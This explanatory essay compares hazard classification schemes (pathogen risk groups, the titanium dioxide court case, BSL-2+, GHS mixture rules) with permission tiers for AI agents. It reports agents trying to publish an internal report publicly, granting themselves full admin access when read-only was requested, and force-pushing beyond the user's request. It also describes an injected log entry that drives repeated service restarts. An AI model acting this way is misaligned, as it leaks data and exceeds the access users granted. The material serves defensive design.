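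A list does not guarantee that everyone gets the same answer, because countries write different lists. Tian and Zheng (2014), in *Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists*, compared the risk groups used by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the EU and China. The three lists agreed on most pathogens, with some striking exceptions. China numbers its groups in reverse, with 1 as the most dangerous, so the table converts them to the usual order.

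| Pathogen | US (NIH) | EU | China (converted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola virus | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Omsk haemorrhagic fever virus | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Yellow fever virus | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Eastern equine encephalitis virus | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Anthrax bacterium | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rabies virus | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Dengue virus | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Eastern equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne brain infection, was in a different group on each list. Before conversion, anthrax was in group 2 on both the American and Chinese lists, but group 2 was the second-mildest group in the United States and the second most dangerous in China.

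Some of these differences come from the definitions. In WHO's 2004 manual, a group 3 pathogen doesn't ordinarily spread from person to person. In the EU's definition it may spread to the community, and in China's it spreads relatively easily. As Tian and Zheng point out, neither the tuberculosis bacterium nor the SARS virus would belong in group 3 under WHO's wording, although the NIH list puts both there. More research on tuberculosis wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because nobody disputes that it spreads.

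China's most dangerous group also includes pathogens not yet found in the country, which may explain why yellow fever ranks higher there. This makes some sense, because people who have never been exposed to a virus are more likely to be susceptible to it. WHO's manual lists a pathogen's absence from the local population among the factors that make an accident worse. Two countries can therefore put the same virus in different groups without either being wrong. Tian and Zheng used lists published between 2000 and 2011, so individual entries may have changed since.

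Whoever writes a list also has to decide what counts as one item. The American and Chinese lists both put the weakened yellow fever virus strain used in vaccines in a lower-risk group than the natural virus. Under a list that named only "yellow fever virus", a vaccine factory would have to treat the two alike.

A tier also depends on what the classification is for. The NIH had anthrax in group 2 for laboratory work, where the concern is accidents, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had it in Category A, its highest category for bioterrorism. A single danger tier for anthrax would have misled people using it for one of these purposes.

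### Is titanium dioxide a carcinogen?

Titanium dioxide makes paint, paper, toothpaste and many pills white. It can reach the lungs as a fine dust, but not when it is in dried paint or sunscreen. Rats that inhale large amounts of the dust can develop lung tumours.

In May 2016, the French agency ANSES proposed classifying titanium dioxide under CLP as a category 1B carcinogen by inhalation, meaning that authorities presume it causes cancer in humans. In September 2017, ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment chose the milder category 2, for suspected carcinogens. The European Commission put this into law in a regulation dated October 2019 and published in February 2020. The classification covered only powder containing at least 1% particles 10 micrometres across or smaller. According to an accompanying note, quoted in the General Court of the European Union's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European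 Commission* (2022), the hazard arises when someone inhales enough dust to impair the lungs' ability to clear it.

Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment challenged the classification. In November 2022 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled it on two grounds.

One ground concerned the rat study on which the classification mainly relied. If rats inhale so much dust that it overwhelms their lungs, tumours may be a result of the overload and reveal little about what smaller amounts would do. The committee therefore had to work out how full the lungs were. It calculated the volume of the dust from its mass and density:

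volume = mass ÷ density

The committee used the standard density of individual particles. But titanium dioxide particles clump together, and the gaps between them make the clumps less dense. A clump that is half air takes up twice the volume calculated from the standard density. The General Court held that the committee should have used a lower density, and that by not doing so it had made a serious error in judging the study reliable.

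The other ground concerned the meaning of CLP, which applies to a substance with the "intrinsic property" to cause cancer. The General Court reasoned that the tumours appear only after the animal has inhaled a certain quantity, and that they result from inflammation as particles build up in the lung. It considered these circumstances external to the substance (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *EU Advocate General Recommends Overturning Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*).

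France and the Commission appealed to the Court of Justice. In February 2025 the Advocate General, whose advice to the court is independent but non-binding, agreed with them that the General Court had replaced the experts' scientific judgement with its own and that "intrinsic properties" should have a broad meaning.

The Court of Justice nevertheless dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025. According to *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the General Court had indeed gone too far, because choosing the right density required a scientific assessment. But the committee hadn't examined whether clumping affected the study's result, and this failure to consider all the relevant factors was enough to annul the classification. The Court of Justice didn't examine the argument about intrinsic properties, because the General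 Court had included it only for completeness. In December 2025, *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) confirmed that the classification and its notes no longer applied.

The Court of Justice confirmed a fault in the assessment that the committee could correct by repeating it with clumping taken into account. The committee might then reach category 2 again, since the Court did not find that the dust is safe or that CLP can't cover a danger that comes from particle size. Someone would probably challenge the new classification too, and a court might have to say what "intrinsic property" means.

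Scientists also disagree about whether the rats' tumours are relevant to people. According to RIVM (2025), the Dutch public health institute, some argue that rat lungs respond differently and that people are unlikely to inhale enough dust to overload theirs. RIVM thinks the danger can't be ruled out and supports the classification as a precaution. It also notes that CLP never defines "intrinsic property" and regrets that the court didn't examine the term. Better studies could settle whether the tumours are relevant to people, but the term would still be undefined.

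The General Court's point about quantity is weak on its own. Every poison needs a sufficient dose, which an LD50 measures, but people still regard toxicity as a property of arsenic. The court's better argument was that other poorly soluble dusts have the same effect. If so, the danger comes from the fine dust rather than titanium dioxide in particular, and a warning that names one substance could push factories toward another dust that is no safer. *Classification of TiO2 powder annulled*, by pinfa, an association of flame-retardant makers, says the question matters for all minerals, including talc.

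On the other side, a worker who opens a sack breathes in the powder as it is, however the same substance would behave in another form. Physical form already matters elsewhere in classification, as with powdered metals. The committee held, and RIVM agrees, that physical characteristics can also justify a health classification.

The EU has separate rules for different uses of the pigment. *ECJ upholds overturning of titanium dioxide's classification*, from Germany's risk assessment institute (BfR), describes several. The EU has banned titanium dioxide in food since August 2022 because its food safety authority couldn't rule out damage to genetic material. Drug companies may still use it in medicines, and cosmetics companies may use it in sunscreen, but not in sprays that could carry it into the lungs. These rules follow actual exposure much more closely than one label could. They also take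 more work, and a review of toothpaste was still under way when BfR wrote.

### The same push to two repositories

Tool calls raise the same question as the pigment. Programmers "push" code when they send it from their machine to a repository on a server. Anthropic points out that the same push can be routine or a leak, depending on where the code goes. Pushing to the team's private repository is a normal part of the job, but pushing to a public one may publish the company's secrets.

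The command can be identical in both cases because programmers usually refer to the destination by a nickname such as "origin", and the actual address is in a settings file. A scheme that puts every push in one tier therefore has the same weakness as the old rule for pathogens. It either interrupts ordinary work all day or lets the leak through.

Before a push runs, auto mode now checks whether the destination repository is public, private or trusted. Software can look this up quickly, so classifying by use doesn't always require an expert. But the check applies only at the time of the push. If the owner makes the repository public a month later, everything in it becomes visible.

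The risk also depended on circumstances in other cases from inside Anthropic. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode stopped both. The second user had asked for a change in access, so a tier for "changing access" would not have revealed the problem. The classifier had to compare the role with the request.

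### Whether the user's words cover the action

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from getting that comparison wrong, not from overlooking the danger.

In one example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes waiting for review). The agent force-pushes, which replaces the branch's history on the server and can erase a colleague's work. Anthropic treats approving the force-push as a mistake because the user never mentioned it. But many programmers tidy pull requests this way, and some would be annoyed if the agent stopped to ask. Both sides know what the command does but disagree about what the user's request permits, so a better analysis of the command wouldn't help.

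Earlier approvals cause similar trouble. Suppose a user lets an agent delete one test database, and ten minutes later the agent is about to delete another. The user might see that approval as covering both databases or only the first. Anthropic takes the narrower view that one approval doesn't establish a pattern. It has tried to improve the classifier's instructions on consent, but every fix it found did more harm than good. This is understandable if the boundary is unclear, because a stricter reading of consent also blocks actions the user wanted.

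Consent becomes harder to trace when an agent passes work to a subagent, because the subagent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally appear. For example, a user might ask why a program runs slowly, and the agent might tell a subagent to delete the program's stored data. The deletion would look authorised to a classifier watching only the subagent. Auto mode therefore also checks the instructions when the agent hands them over, while the classifier can still compare them with the user's own words.

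If reviewers rate harm and consent separately, they can at least see which one they disagree about. Anthropic did this when it analysed sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It scored the severity of the harm from 0 to 10. A reversible change to a local file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Two reviewers might both give a deletion a 7 for harm and disagree only about how explicitly the user had asked for it, which a single tier would not show.

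A designer can also block certain actions regardless of consent, as Anthropic did with auto mode's hard denials. The classifier still has to detect a secret and an outside destination, but it doesn't have to interpret the user's request.

### How often coders agree on "destructive"

The survey of MCP tools measures how unclear one of these boundaries is. The two language models that Yao and colleagues used as coders agreed in 89% of cases on whether a tool was destructive and in 95% on what confirmation the server required.

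Those percentages make the two questions look more alike than they are, because coders agree on some answers by luck. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the final labels, 73% of the tools were destructive. Two coders who answered at random, each choosing "destructive" 73% of the time, would agree on about 61% of tools (0.73² + 0.27²). The models agreed on about 89%, which is 28 of the 39 percentage points possible above chance, giving a kappa of about 0.72. The published figure, calculated from the models' actual answers, is 0.70. Chance agreement is lower for confirmation because it has five possible answers, so 95% agreement gives a kappa of 0.93.

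A coder can usually settle the question about confirmation by finding the line of code that triggers it. To decide whether a tool is destructive, the coder has to imagine how people will use it and what it would take to repair the damage. The models were instructed to look for effects that are "hard to undo", but the instructions didn't specify how hard.

People also found this difficult. The two who checked a sample of 60 tools weren't sure whether four were destructive. They agreed with the models on 51 of the other 56. In all five disagreements, the models had labeled a tool destructive, but the people considered its action reversible or harmless, as with renaming a project.

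This may mean the models applied a lower threshold for danger, but five cases are weak evidence. The models labelled 48 of the 60 tools destructive, so even if the disagreements had fallen at random, all five would have involved tools the models called destructive about one time in three. If the people's narrower view is right, Yao and colleagues estimate that about 12% of the tools they counted as destructive would no longer count.

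Renaming a project shows why neither side is simply wrong. If only one person uses the project, they can change the name back in seconds, but if other programs find it by its name, they may stop working until somebody discovers why.

### Hard cases for three common words

Permission schemes rely heavily on the words "reversible", "external" and "destructive". All three work well for typical actions and become unreliable for unusual ones.

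Some email services hold each message for 30 seconds so that the sender can cancel it. This makes the email reversible for a person who spots a typo just after pressing "send". An email sent by an agent is irreversible for practical purposes, because the user may be in a meeting and, even if notified at once, has only half a minute to see the notification, read the email, notice the mistake and cancel.

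If the host instead held every message for an hour in a visible outbox, the same email would be reversible for most users. Reversibility therefore depends partly on the system around the action, and a designer can sometimes move an action into a milder tier by adding a delay or saving a copy, as Caper does for files. However, an hour is a long time to wait if a driver needs the email to know which entrance to use.

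"External" is easier to check when a designer replaces it with a list, such as auto mode's list of trusted servers and services. But a list can't show who is entitled to see a particular file. For example, emailing the payroll to every employee is a leak even though the email stays inside the company.

For each of the three words, the next table gives an example of each kind of error and a criterion that would sort both examples correctly.

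| Word | Harmless action that fits it | Harmful action that doesn't | More exact criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Emailing a supplier the correct delivery date | Deleting a live database that takes a day to restore from a backup | A mistake would cause serious harm before anyone could notice and undo it |
| External | Publishing an approved press release | Emailing the payroll to all staff | People could see data that they aren't entitled to see |
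| Destructive | Deleting a temporary file | Adding a setting that switches off backups | Someone would lose data or a protection that they still need |

The more exact criteria are about use, so they need more information. Software can detect whether a call deletes a file, but not always whether someone still needs that file. "Serious harm" is also open to dispute, and a designer may have to replace it with something cruder, such as any interruption to a live service that lasts more than an hour. Another designer might choose ten minutes, but once the rule gives a number, two engineers who disagree about a database can settle the dispute by timing a restore from backup.

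## Category drift: how tiers change after they are set

Suppose two engineers agree that deleting a database belongs in the stricter of two permission tiers if it would interrupt a live service for more than an hour. They time a restore from backup at 40 minutes and choose the milder tier. A year later the database has grown, and a restore takes two hours. The deletion now meets the criterion for the stricter tier, but nothing has prompted anyone to review the classification.

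Tiers also drift when laboratories invent levels between the official ones, when pathogens and chemicals stay in tiers that newer evidence no longer supports, and when legislators add categories or widen a scheme's scope. The mix of items in a tier can also change until the tier's control no longer suits most of them.

### BSL-2+, a level with several definitions

Moving from BSL-2 to BSL-3 is expensive because the requirements extend to the building. Extra gloves are easy to buy, but BSL-3 ventilation may require construction work. Some American universities therefore use an intermediate level, BSL-2+, in which staff work in a BSL-2 room and take some of the BSL-3 precautions.

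Minimum requirements differ among Boston University's *Enhanced Biosafety Level 2 (BSL-2+) Guidance*, Vanderbilt's *Biosafety Level 2 with Enhanced Practices (BSL-2+) for Basic Research Applications* and Dartmouth's *Biosafety Level Determination Guidelines* (2022).

| Precaution | Boston University | Vanderbilt | Dartmouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Disposable gown or full-body suit | Disposable gown | Disposable gown |
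| Gloves | Two pairs | Two pairs | Two pairs |
| Respirator | Yes | Only if a risk assessment or the lead researcher calls for it | Not in the minimum |
| Inward airflow | Yes | Not in the minimum | Already recommended at BSL-2 |

A researcher who moved from Boston University to Vanderbilt could therefore repeat an experiment at the same nominal level without a respirator or inward airflow. Boston University's own guidance is unclear about respirators. It lists them among the minimum additions, but a later passage makes them depend on a risk assessment. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* includes respiratory protection in its definition of BSL-2+, so a laboratory that met only Vanderbilt's or Dartmouth's minimum would not satisfy that definition.

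The idea of combining the two levels is decades old. American guidelines let laboratories reach BSL-3 by following BSL-3 practices in a BSL-2 facility. In 1997, *Achieving Biosafety Level 3 through the Use of Biosafety Level 2 Facilities* reported a national mail survey which found that 2% of the activities designated as BSL-3 were done this way. The paper presents this as evidence that flexible guidelines are useful, although the low figure could also mean that few laboratories needed the option. The figure doesn't show how common BSL-2+ is today, because universities also use that label for work that doesn't otherwise call for BSL-3.

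BSL-2+ is useful to an institution without a BSL-3 building. It is the highest level that Dartmouth permits, so without it the university would have to turn some projects away or run them with fewer precautions. But when several institutions invent the same intermediate level, the gap between BSL-2 and BSL-3 is probably too large for much of their work. BSL-3 requires both cheap and expensive precautions, and some experiments need only the cheap ones. Most of the confusion about BSL-2+ comes from the shared name, which an authority could fix by publishing one definition.

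Agent permission systems have a similar gap. Claude Code's auto mode is a middle option between approving every command and turning off the checks. Codex's auto-review does a similar job under different rules, so a company policy that allowed "automatic approval" would permit different actions in the two programs.

### A bacterium still in risk group 3

In 2019, *Biosafety and biosecurity requirements for Orientia spp. diagnosis and research* called on all countries to move the bacterium that causes scrub typhus from risk group 3 to group 2. The bacterium doesn't spread from person to person, and antibiotics such as doxycycline work against it. Nobody had reported a laboratory infection for nearly 20 years.

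The bacterium may be in its tier because microbiologists used to place it in the genus *Rickettsia*, whose more dangerous members include the cause of epidemic typhus. The Australian and New Zealand standard lists *Rickettsia* in group 3 and doesn't mention *Orientia*, the newer name.

The infection record is weaker evidence than it looks. Many laboratories handled the bacterium under BSL-3 conditions during those years, so the lack of infections may partly show that the precautions worked. But many regions where scrub typhus is common have few biosafety regulations, and some laboratories there probably took fewer precautions, though infections there may have gone unreported.

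Whether lack of spread is a reason to move the scrub typhus bacterium from group 3 to group 2 depends on whose definition applies. The EU's definition of group 3 includes a possible risk of spread to the community, so a bacterium that doesn't pass between people fits it poorly. But Vanderbilt defines group 3 as pathogens with serious or lethal effects and a low risk to the community, and group 2 as those whose disease is rarely serious. Under those definitions, the bacterium's group depends on how serious scrub typhus is when doctors can treat it, not on whether it spreads.

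Keeping the bacterium in too high a group means that work on it requires a BSL-3 laboratory, which is expensive to build and has high electricity bills because it can't recirculate air. Laboratories without these facilities often avoid the work. The 2019 review says this has probably held back research and vaccine development, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

The effect on diagnosis is mostly indirect. Routine tests look for antibodies or genetic material and don't involve growing the bacterium, but manufacturers need cultures to make some of those tests. More directly, British guidance quoted in the review lets a hospital laboratory examine an unidentified sample at containment level 2, the British equivalent of BSL-2, but requires level 3 if the patient's history suggests a group 3 pathogen. A doctor who writes "possible scrub typhus" on the form could therefore make the sample harder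 to test.

The review would keep BSL-3 for the riskiest procedures. It suggests BSL-2 for most work with up to 500 ml of culture at no more than a million bacteria per millilitre, and a higher level for larger volumes at higher concentrations. These cut-offs don't cover 50 ml at ten million per millilitre, for example, so a biosafety professional would have to decide the level.

After WHO dropped risk groups the next year, only laboratories in countries whose laws still relied on them needed a reclassification. Old entries can also remain in local documents. Dartmouth's 2022 guidelines still list the bacterium, under the name *Rickettsia*, among organisms that can spread through the air. The university adapted the list from a California regulation and a textbook, which suggests how an entry can stay on a list after the reasons for it no longer apply.

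Official lists can lag behind one another even within one agency. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) co-publishes the country's main biosafety manual, whose sixth edition came out in June 2020. NIH later changed the risk groups of West Nile virus and Saint Louis encephalitis virus in its own research guidelines to match that edition. It proposed the changes in August 2023 and published the final version in April 2024, almost four years after the manual (NIH, 2024).

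### Chemical entries that nobody removes

When the European Commission proposed revising the CLP regulation in 2022, it complained of many "erroneous or obsolete" classifications in ECHA's inventory. An entry can become obsolete without anyone making a mistake. A company might classify a solvent correctly from the studies available in 2011, stop selling it in 2014 and ignore a 2016 study that finds it more toxic. The company has little reason to update the entry, and a buyer can't tell the old entry from one checked last month.

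Respondents to the Commission's consultation thought ECHA should be able to delete incomplete, incorrect or obsolete entries after informing the company. Deletion would make the inventory easier to trust, but ECHA would need to know which entries were out of date. A lone severe classification might be an uncorrected error or come from the only company that had read a new study.

In 2024, the EU added a duty to explain any classification milder than the most severe one in the inventory. This makes old entries more important, because an obsolete severe entry creates paperwork for every other supplier of the substance. Obsolete mild entries don't create this work, but they may falsely reassure buyers.

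### When the scheme itself changes

In 2023 the EU added hazard classes to CLP that the UN's GHS did not have. Some cover endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones. The others cover substances that persist in the environment and either accumulate in living things or travel easily through soil and water.

A plasticiser that disrupts hormones might have needed no health warning under the old rules, while the same plasticiser needs one now. Its manufacturer may still be able to sell it without that warning in a country that follows only the UN classes. The meaning of a missing warning therefore depends on the year and the country. It can also mean that nobody has checked for the hazard. At the time of the proposal, the Commission was still assessing whether to require more data on endocrine disruption.

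Acting alone let the EU warn people about these hazards without waiting for international agreement, but it also means exporters have to classify the same product twice, which the GHS was meant to prevent. The UN scheme keeps changing too, and each government has to decide whether and when to adopt additions such as global warming potential.

American biosafety rules may soon cover much more work. The current NIH guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they can cover adding a gene to a harmless bacterium but not growing an unmodified pathogen. The proposed replacement would also cover natural organisms that cause human disease, according to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026). NIH's *Request for Comment* combines this wider scope with less "red tape for low-risk research", and CITI Program (2026), a research training provider, reports that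 the draft introduces review categories based on risk.

NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page dates the start of this reform to September 2025 and the draft to 19 August 2026, with comments accepted until 19 October. The *LS6 Biosafety Modernization Initiative Slides* (2026) list autumn 2026 as the planned date for the final version. If NIH adopts the draft, a statement that a laboratory "complies with NIH biosafety rules" will cover more pathogens than before, and an old certificate won't show that the laboratory meets the new requirements.

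A separate federal policy sorts dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful, into "prohibited" and "potential" categories. CITI Program explains that the government may fund research in the "potential" category after the institution assesses it and a single national body reviews it. The category depends partly on what the research could produce, so the pathogen's risk group alone does not determine it.

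### More tools that act

A tier can also drift because people start using different items in it, even if its definition and the items themselves stay the same. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into tools that read data (perception), analyse it (reasoning), or change something outside the agent (action). Fourteen people checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

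Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of monthly downloads over the 16 months, although they made up only 36% of the published tools. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The number of servers with tools for making payments also grew, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Installing a server with nine look-up tools and one that deletes files therefore counts as nine perception uses and one action use, even if the agent only deletes files. The figures also leave out servers that run on their developers' own machines and need no download. The starting figure of 27% comes from the month of MCP's launch, when there were few servers to install. The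 direction of the change is more reliable than its size, and the 65% figure does not measure the share of tool calls that change something.

Even so, a shift of this kind can make a sensible control wasteful. The tier in the earlier example held 100 calls with an expected loss of $60 each and 900 with an expected loss of $1 each, and reviewing them all produced a net gain of $520. Suppose agents then start editing more files, adding 1,000 calls with an expected loss of $1 each. Reviewing the whole tier now costs $10,000 and prevents $6,320 of harm, a net loss of $3,680. But dropping all the reviews would give up the $4,300 net gain from reviewing the 100 calls with the $60 expected loss, which are still in the tier.

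Stein concludes that "action" is becoming too broad a category and suggests dividing it by properties such as reversibility and consequences. This would help with narrow tools, such as one that transfers cryptocurrency, but less with a browser tool, which can download a useful file or malware. As agents do more of their work through general tools like browsers, a tool's tier becomes a weaker guide to what the agent is doing.

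### Servers that change after approval

Stein read each server's documentation once, so the rise in action tools reflects which servers people installed. The servers themselves also change. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry taken between 30 April and 28 July 2026. Among servers that appeared in enough snapshots to compare, 75.2% never changed their registry entry.

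Descriptions changed even less. Bharti found that 3.3% of servers had rewritten theirs within 30 days and 6.85% within 89 days. Afsar, citing the same study, reports that 8.6% ever did.

These figures suggest that servers' public descriptions seldom change, but they don't cover the tools, their annotations or the code behind them. A developer could add a tool that deletes invoices without changing the description, and Bharti warns against treating a stable entry as a sign of stable behaviour. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked tools through successive versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. It sampled different servers, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that tools change far more often than descriptions.

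*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the registry's version history up to August 2026 and found what looks like much more change. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or internet address, and 36.4% had rewritten the description. Most of the difference from Bharti's figure comes from which servers were counted. The 3,242 servers with rewritten descriptions are 15% of all 21,643 in the registry. Kraishan's data also cover 11 months instead of three.

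Kraishan classes 40.6% of the multi-version servers as having changed "silently", meaning their identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Many of these changes may only improve the wording. The 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their name but moved to a different host are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but the protocol does not notify users who approved a server at its old address that the agent's requests, and any data in them, now go somewhere else. Neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

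### What a review needs

A tool's tier needs review when the tool changes, so the host has to detect changes. When the user approves a tool, the host can store a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the text of the tool's definition and annotations. Any later edit to that text produces a different code. Kraishan recommends that a move to a new host also require fresh consent, and that the registry start recording tool definitions. None of these measures detects a change to the code on a remote server if the developer leaves the text alone.

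Bharti found that a reviewer who saved time by checking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would catch only about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions were later rewritten. About half of all the servers that changed in the test period were new and had no history to rank. Bharti recommends checking a description whenever its fingerprint changes, which happened about 20 times a day, and going through the whole registry periodically. A monthly pass through 19,000 servers means about 630 checks a day. By 24 October, the registry held 49,562 records, according to *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026), which would raise that to about 1,650.

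An expiry date is a poor substitute for detecting changes. Bharti runs a commercial service that screens MCP servers, and 747 of its 18,543 verdicts applied to descriptions that were no longer published. Only 13 of those 747 had passed their expiry date. About half had been out of date from the start because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. This is one company's system, but any reviewer who works from old data can make the same mistake.

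Expiry dates are more useful when the evidence changes and the item does not. Twenty years without a reported scrub typhus infection produced no event to trigger a review, and neither does a database that grows a little every day. A fixed date ensures that someone reviews the classification anyway. The scheme as a whole also needs review dates, because a tier may fill up with harmless calls even if every item in it is correctly classified. A designer could bring that review forward whenever a tier's share of calls doubles.

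Someone also has to be responsible for the review. Vanderbilt requires a named person to oversee BSL-2+ work and review its safety manual at least once a year. Staff who haven't worked at that level for over a year must review its practices again before working alone. No one has similar responsibility for the classification of the scrub typhus bacterium. Countries without clear rules often look to American or British ones, so a regulator may keep a classification because another country uses it, even though nobody in either country has recently examined the reasons for it.

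Lowering an item's tier is harder than raising it. An official who relaxes a rule may get the blame for the next infection, but few people notice the research that a strict rule prevented. Dartmouth's biosafety committee has explicit authority to lower a containment level as well as raise it. Such authority works best with a deadline for decisions, because without one a committee can keep the stricter level by leaving a request unanswered.

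An expired permission should not automatically become looser. Bharti's service marks a verdict as stale when the tool's description changes, but never softens a failing verdict until it has screened the new text. Similarly, when permission to run a tool freely expires, a host could go back to asking the user for approval, but it could keep refusing a forbidden tool until its owner decides otherwise. If the accounting firm from the earlier example marks its invoice look-up as read-only, the owner might have two weeks to inspect the code and either move the tool to a lower tier or give a reason for leaving it where it is. If the tool moves down, any edit to its definition would bring back the approval prompt until the owner had checked the new version.

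## Why low-risk parts can add up to a high-risk whole

Suppose the owner inspects the accounting firm's code and lets the invoice look-up run without approval, which is reasonable for a tool that only reads. The company also lets its agent post updates to a public help page as part of everyday work. Both decisions may be correct, but the agent can now copy a customer's invoice onto a public page without anyone approving it. A tier describes one item on its own, so even correct tiers don't show what the items can do together.

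### How the GHS classifies mixtures

Chemical suppliers face this problem constantly because so many of their products are mixtures. The United Nations text gives them three methods, in a fixed order. If someone has tested the mixture itself for acute toxicity, the test result decides the category. If not, the classifier looks for a similar mixture that someone has tested. For example, a new batch of the same product normally keeps the old batch's category. Only when neither is available does the classifier calculate the mixture's toxicity from its ingredients:

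100 ÷ ATEmix = sum of (Ci ÷ ATEi)

- ATEmix is the acute toxicity estimate for the whole mixture, in mg/kg if the danger is from swallowing it.
- Ci is the concentration of ingredient i, as a percentage.
- ATEi is the acute toxicity estimate for ingredient i, which is its LD50 if one is available.

REACHOnline's *Criteria for classification of mixtures as acutely toxic* reproduces the EU's version of these rules, and OSHA's *Health Hazard Criteria (Mandatory)* contains the version for American workplaces.

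A poison with an LD50 of 40 mg/kg is in category 2. If a liquid is 10% this poison and 90% water, the classifier ignores the water, so the sum is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25, and ATEmix is 100 ÷ 0.25, or 400 mg/kg. This matches the liquid's composition, since 400 mg of it contains 40 mg of poison. The liquid is therefore in category 4, and its label has an exclamation mark instead of the skull used for the pure poison.

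The result changes if the poison's supplier gives only its category, not its LD50. The classifier then has to use the standard value for category 2, which is 5 mg/kg, at the dangerous end of the range. The sum becomes 10 ÷ 5, or 2, and ATEmix is 50 mg/kg, so the same liquid stays in category 2 and keeps the skull-and-crossbones symbol. This caution is sensible, since the poison might have been that toxic. But anyone who combines items needs the measurements behind their tiers, or has to assume each item is as dangerous as its tier allows.

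### Small amounts and unknown ingredients

The formula is a kind of average. The concentrations can't add up to more than 100%, so the calculated toxicity of a mixture never exceeds that of its most toxic ingredient. Small amounts of several toxic ingredients can still put a mixture in a more severe category than any one of those amounts would alone.

Classifiers normally leave out ingredients below 1%. Imagine a product with ten different poisons at 0.9% each, all with an LD50 of 4 mg/kg. Any one of them alone in water would give a toxicity estimate of 444 mg/kg, which is category 4. The ten together give 44 mg/kg, which is category 2. A classifier who applied the 1% cut-off mechanically would ignore all ten and find no acute toxicity. The GHS therefore makes an exception when there is reason to think an ingredient below 1% matters, especially one in category 1 or 2.

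Some cut-offs apply to the combined amount of several ingredients. Under the EU's rules for eye damage, as ECHA presents them, a mixture goes into the severe category if ingredients that cause irreversible damage together make up more than 3% of it. Two such ingredients at 2% each would put the mixture in that category, although either one alone would put it only in the milder category.

If untested ingredients make up more than 10% of the mixture, the classifier subtracts their share from the 100 in the formula. If 30% of the liquid in the earlier example were an untested perfume instead of water, the estimate would be 70 ÷ 0.25, or 280 mg/kg, and the liquid would move up to category 3. This correction amounts to assuming that the unknown part is as toxic as the rest. MCP's default is stricter, since a tool without annotations counts as destructive.

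### Bleach and ammonia

Addition works only if the ingredients don't interact. The GHS defines a mixture as substances that do not react with each other, and if a reaction during manufacturing creates a new product, the manufacturer must classify that product separately. Ingredients can also strengthen each other's effects without reacting. Classifiers must consider any information they have about this, but the GHS doesn't require testing for it.

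None of these rules covers separate products that a customer mixes at home. Household bleach and ammonia, for example, give off toxic gases when mixed. Each manufacturer classifies only its own product, so both classifications can be correct and still miss this hazard. The formula would miss it too, because it averages the toxicity of what is in the bottles, and the gases form only after mixing. The customer's main protection is a warning on the bottle not to mix it with other cleaners. A tier for bleach alone could not replace that warning, because the hazard comes from the combination.

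### Refunds, deletions and private files

The ingredients of a mixture can't total more than 100%, but an agent's actions can keep adding up without such a limit. If an agent may refund up to $50 without approval, 200 refunds of $49 cost the company $9,800, even though each is within the rules. As in the earlier example, a $5 review isn't worthwhile for a refund with an expected loss of $1. But if a manager could review all 200 together for $20 and catch 80% of the harm, the review would prevent $160 of the $200 expected loss.

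Several deletions can do more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. If a company keeps three copies of a database, deleting one or two does almost no harm, but deleting all three destroys the data. An agent that judged each deletion by its typical loss would treat the third like the first two.

When an agent posts an invoice on a public help page, the harm comes from combining two actions, much as mixing bleach and ammonia produces a toxic gas. Looking up an invoice harms nobody by itself, and neither does posting a notice about opening hours. The harm occurs when information from the first call passes into the second. A limit on the number of calls wouldn't prevent this, because the agent needs only one of each.

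### Running totals

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps running totals while an agent works. In one example, an attacker plants a log entry that leads an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service unavailable.

Before a task begins, a language model extracts any limits in the user's request, such as "at most three emails" or a single permitted recipient. It also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. Each category has a list of allowed tools and three thresholds, which limit total tool calls, calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text the model processes. Du and colleagues set each threshold at the 95th percentile of past runs without attacks. If new tasks resemble the old ones, each threshold will stop about 5% of harmless runs, and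 the three together will stop between 5% and 15%.

Ordinary software then checks every call. It blocks calls that break the user's limits or use a tool outside the list. Passing one of the three thresholds only makes the software hold the call and prompt the agent to reread the request and consider whether the action is necessary. The software also raises that threshold by half so that it doesn't interrupt the agent at every further call.

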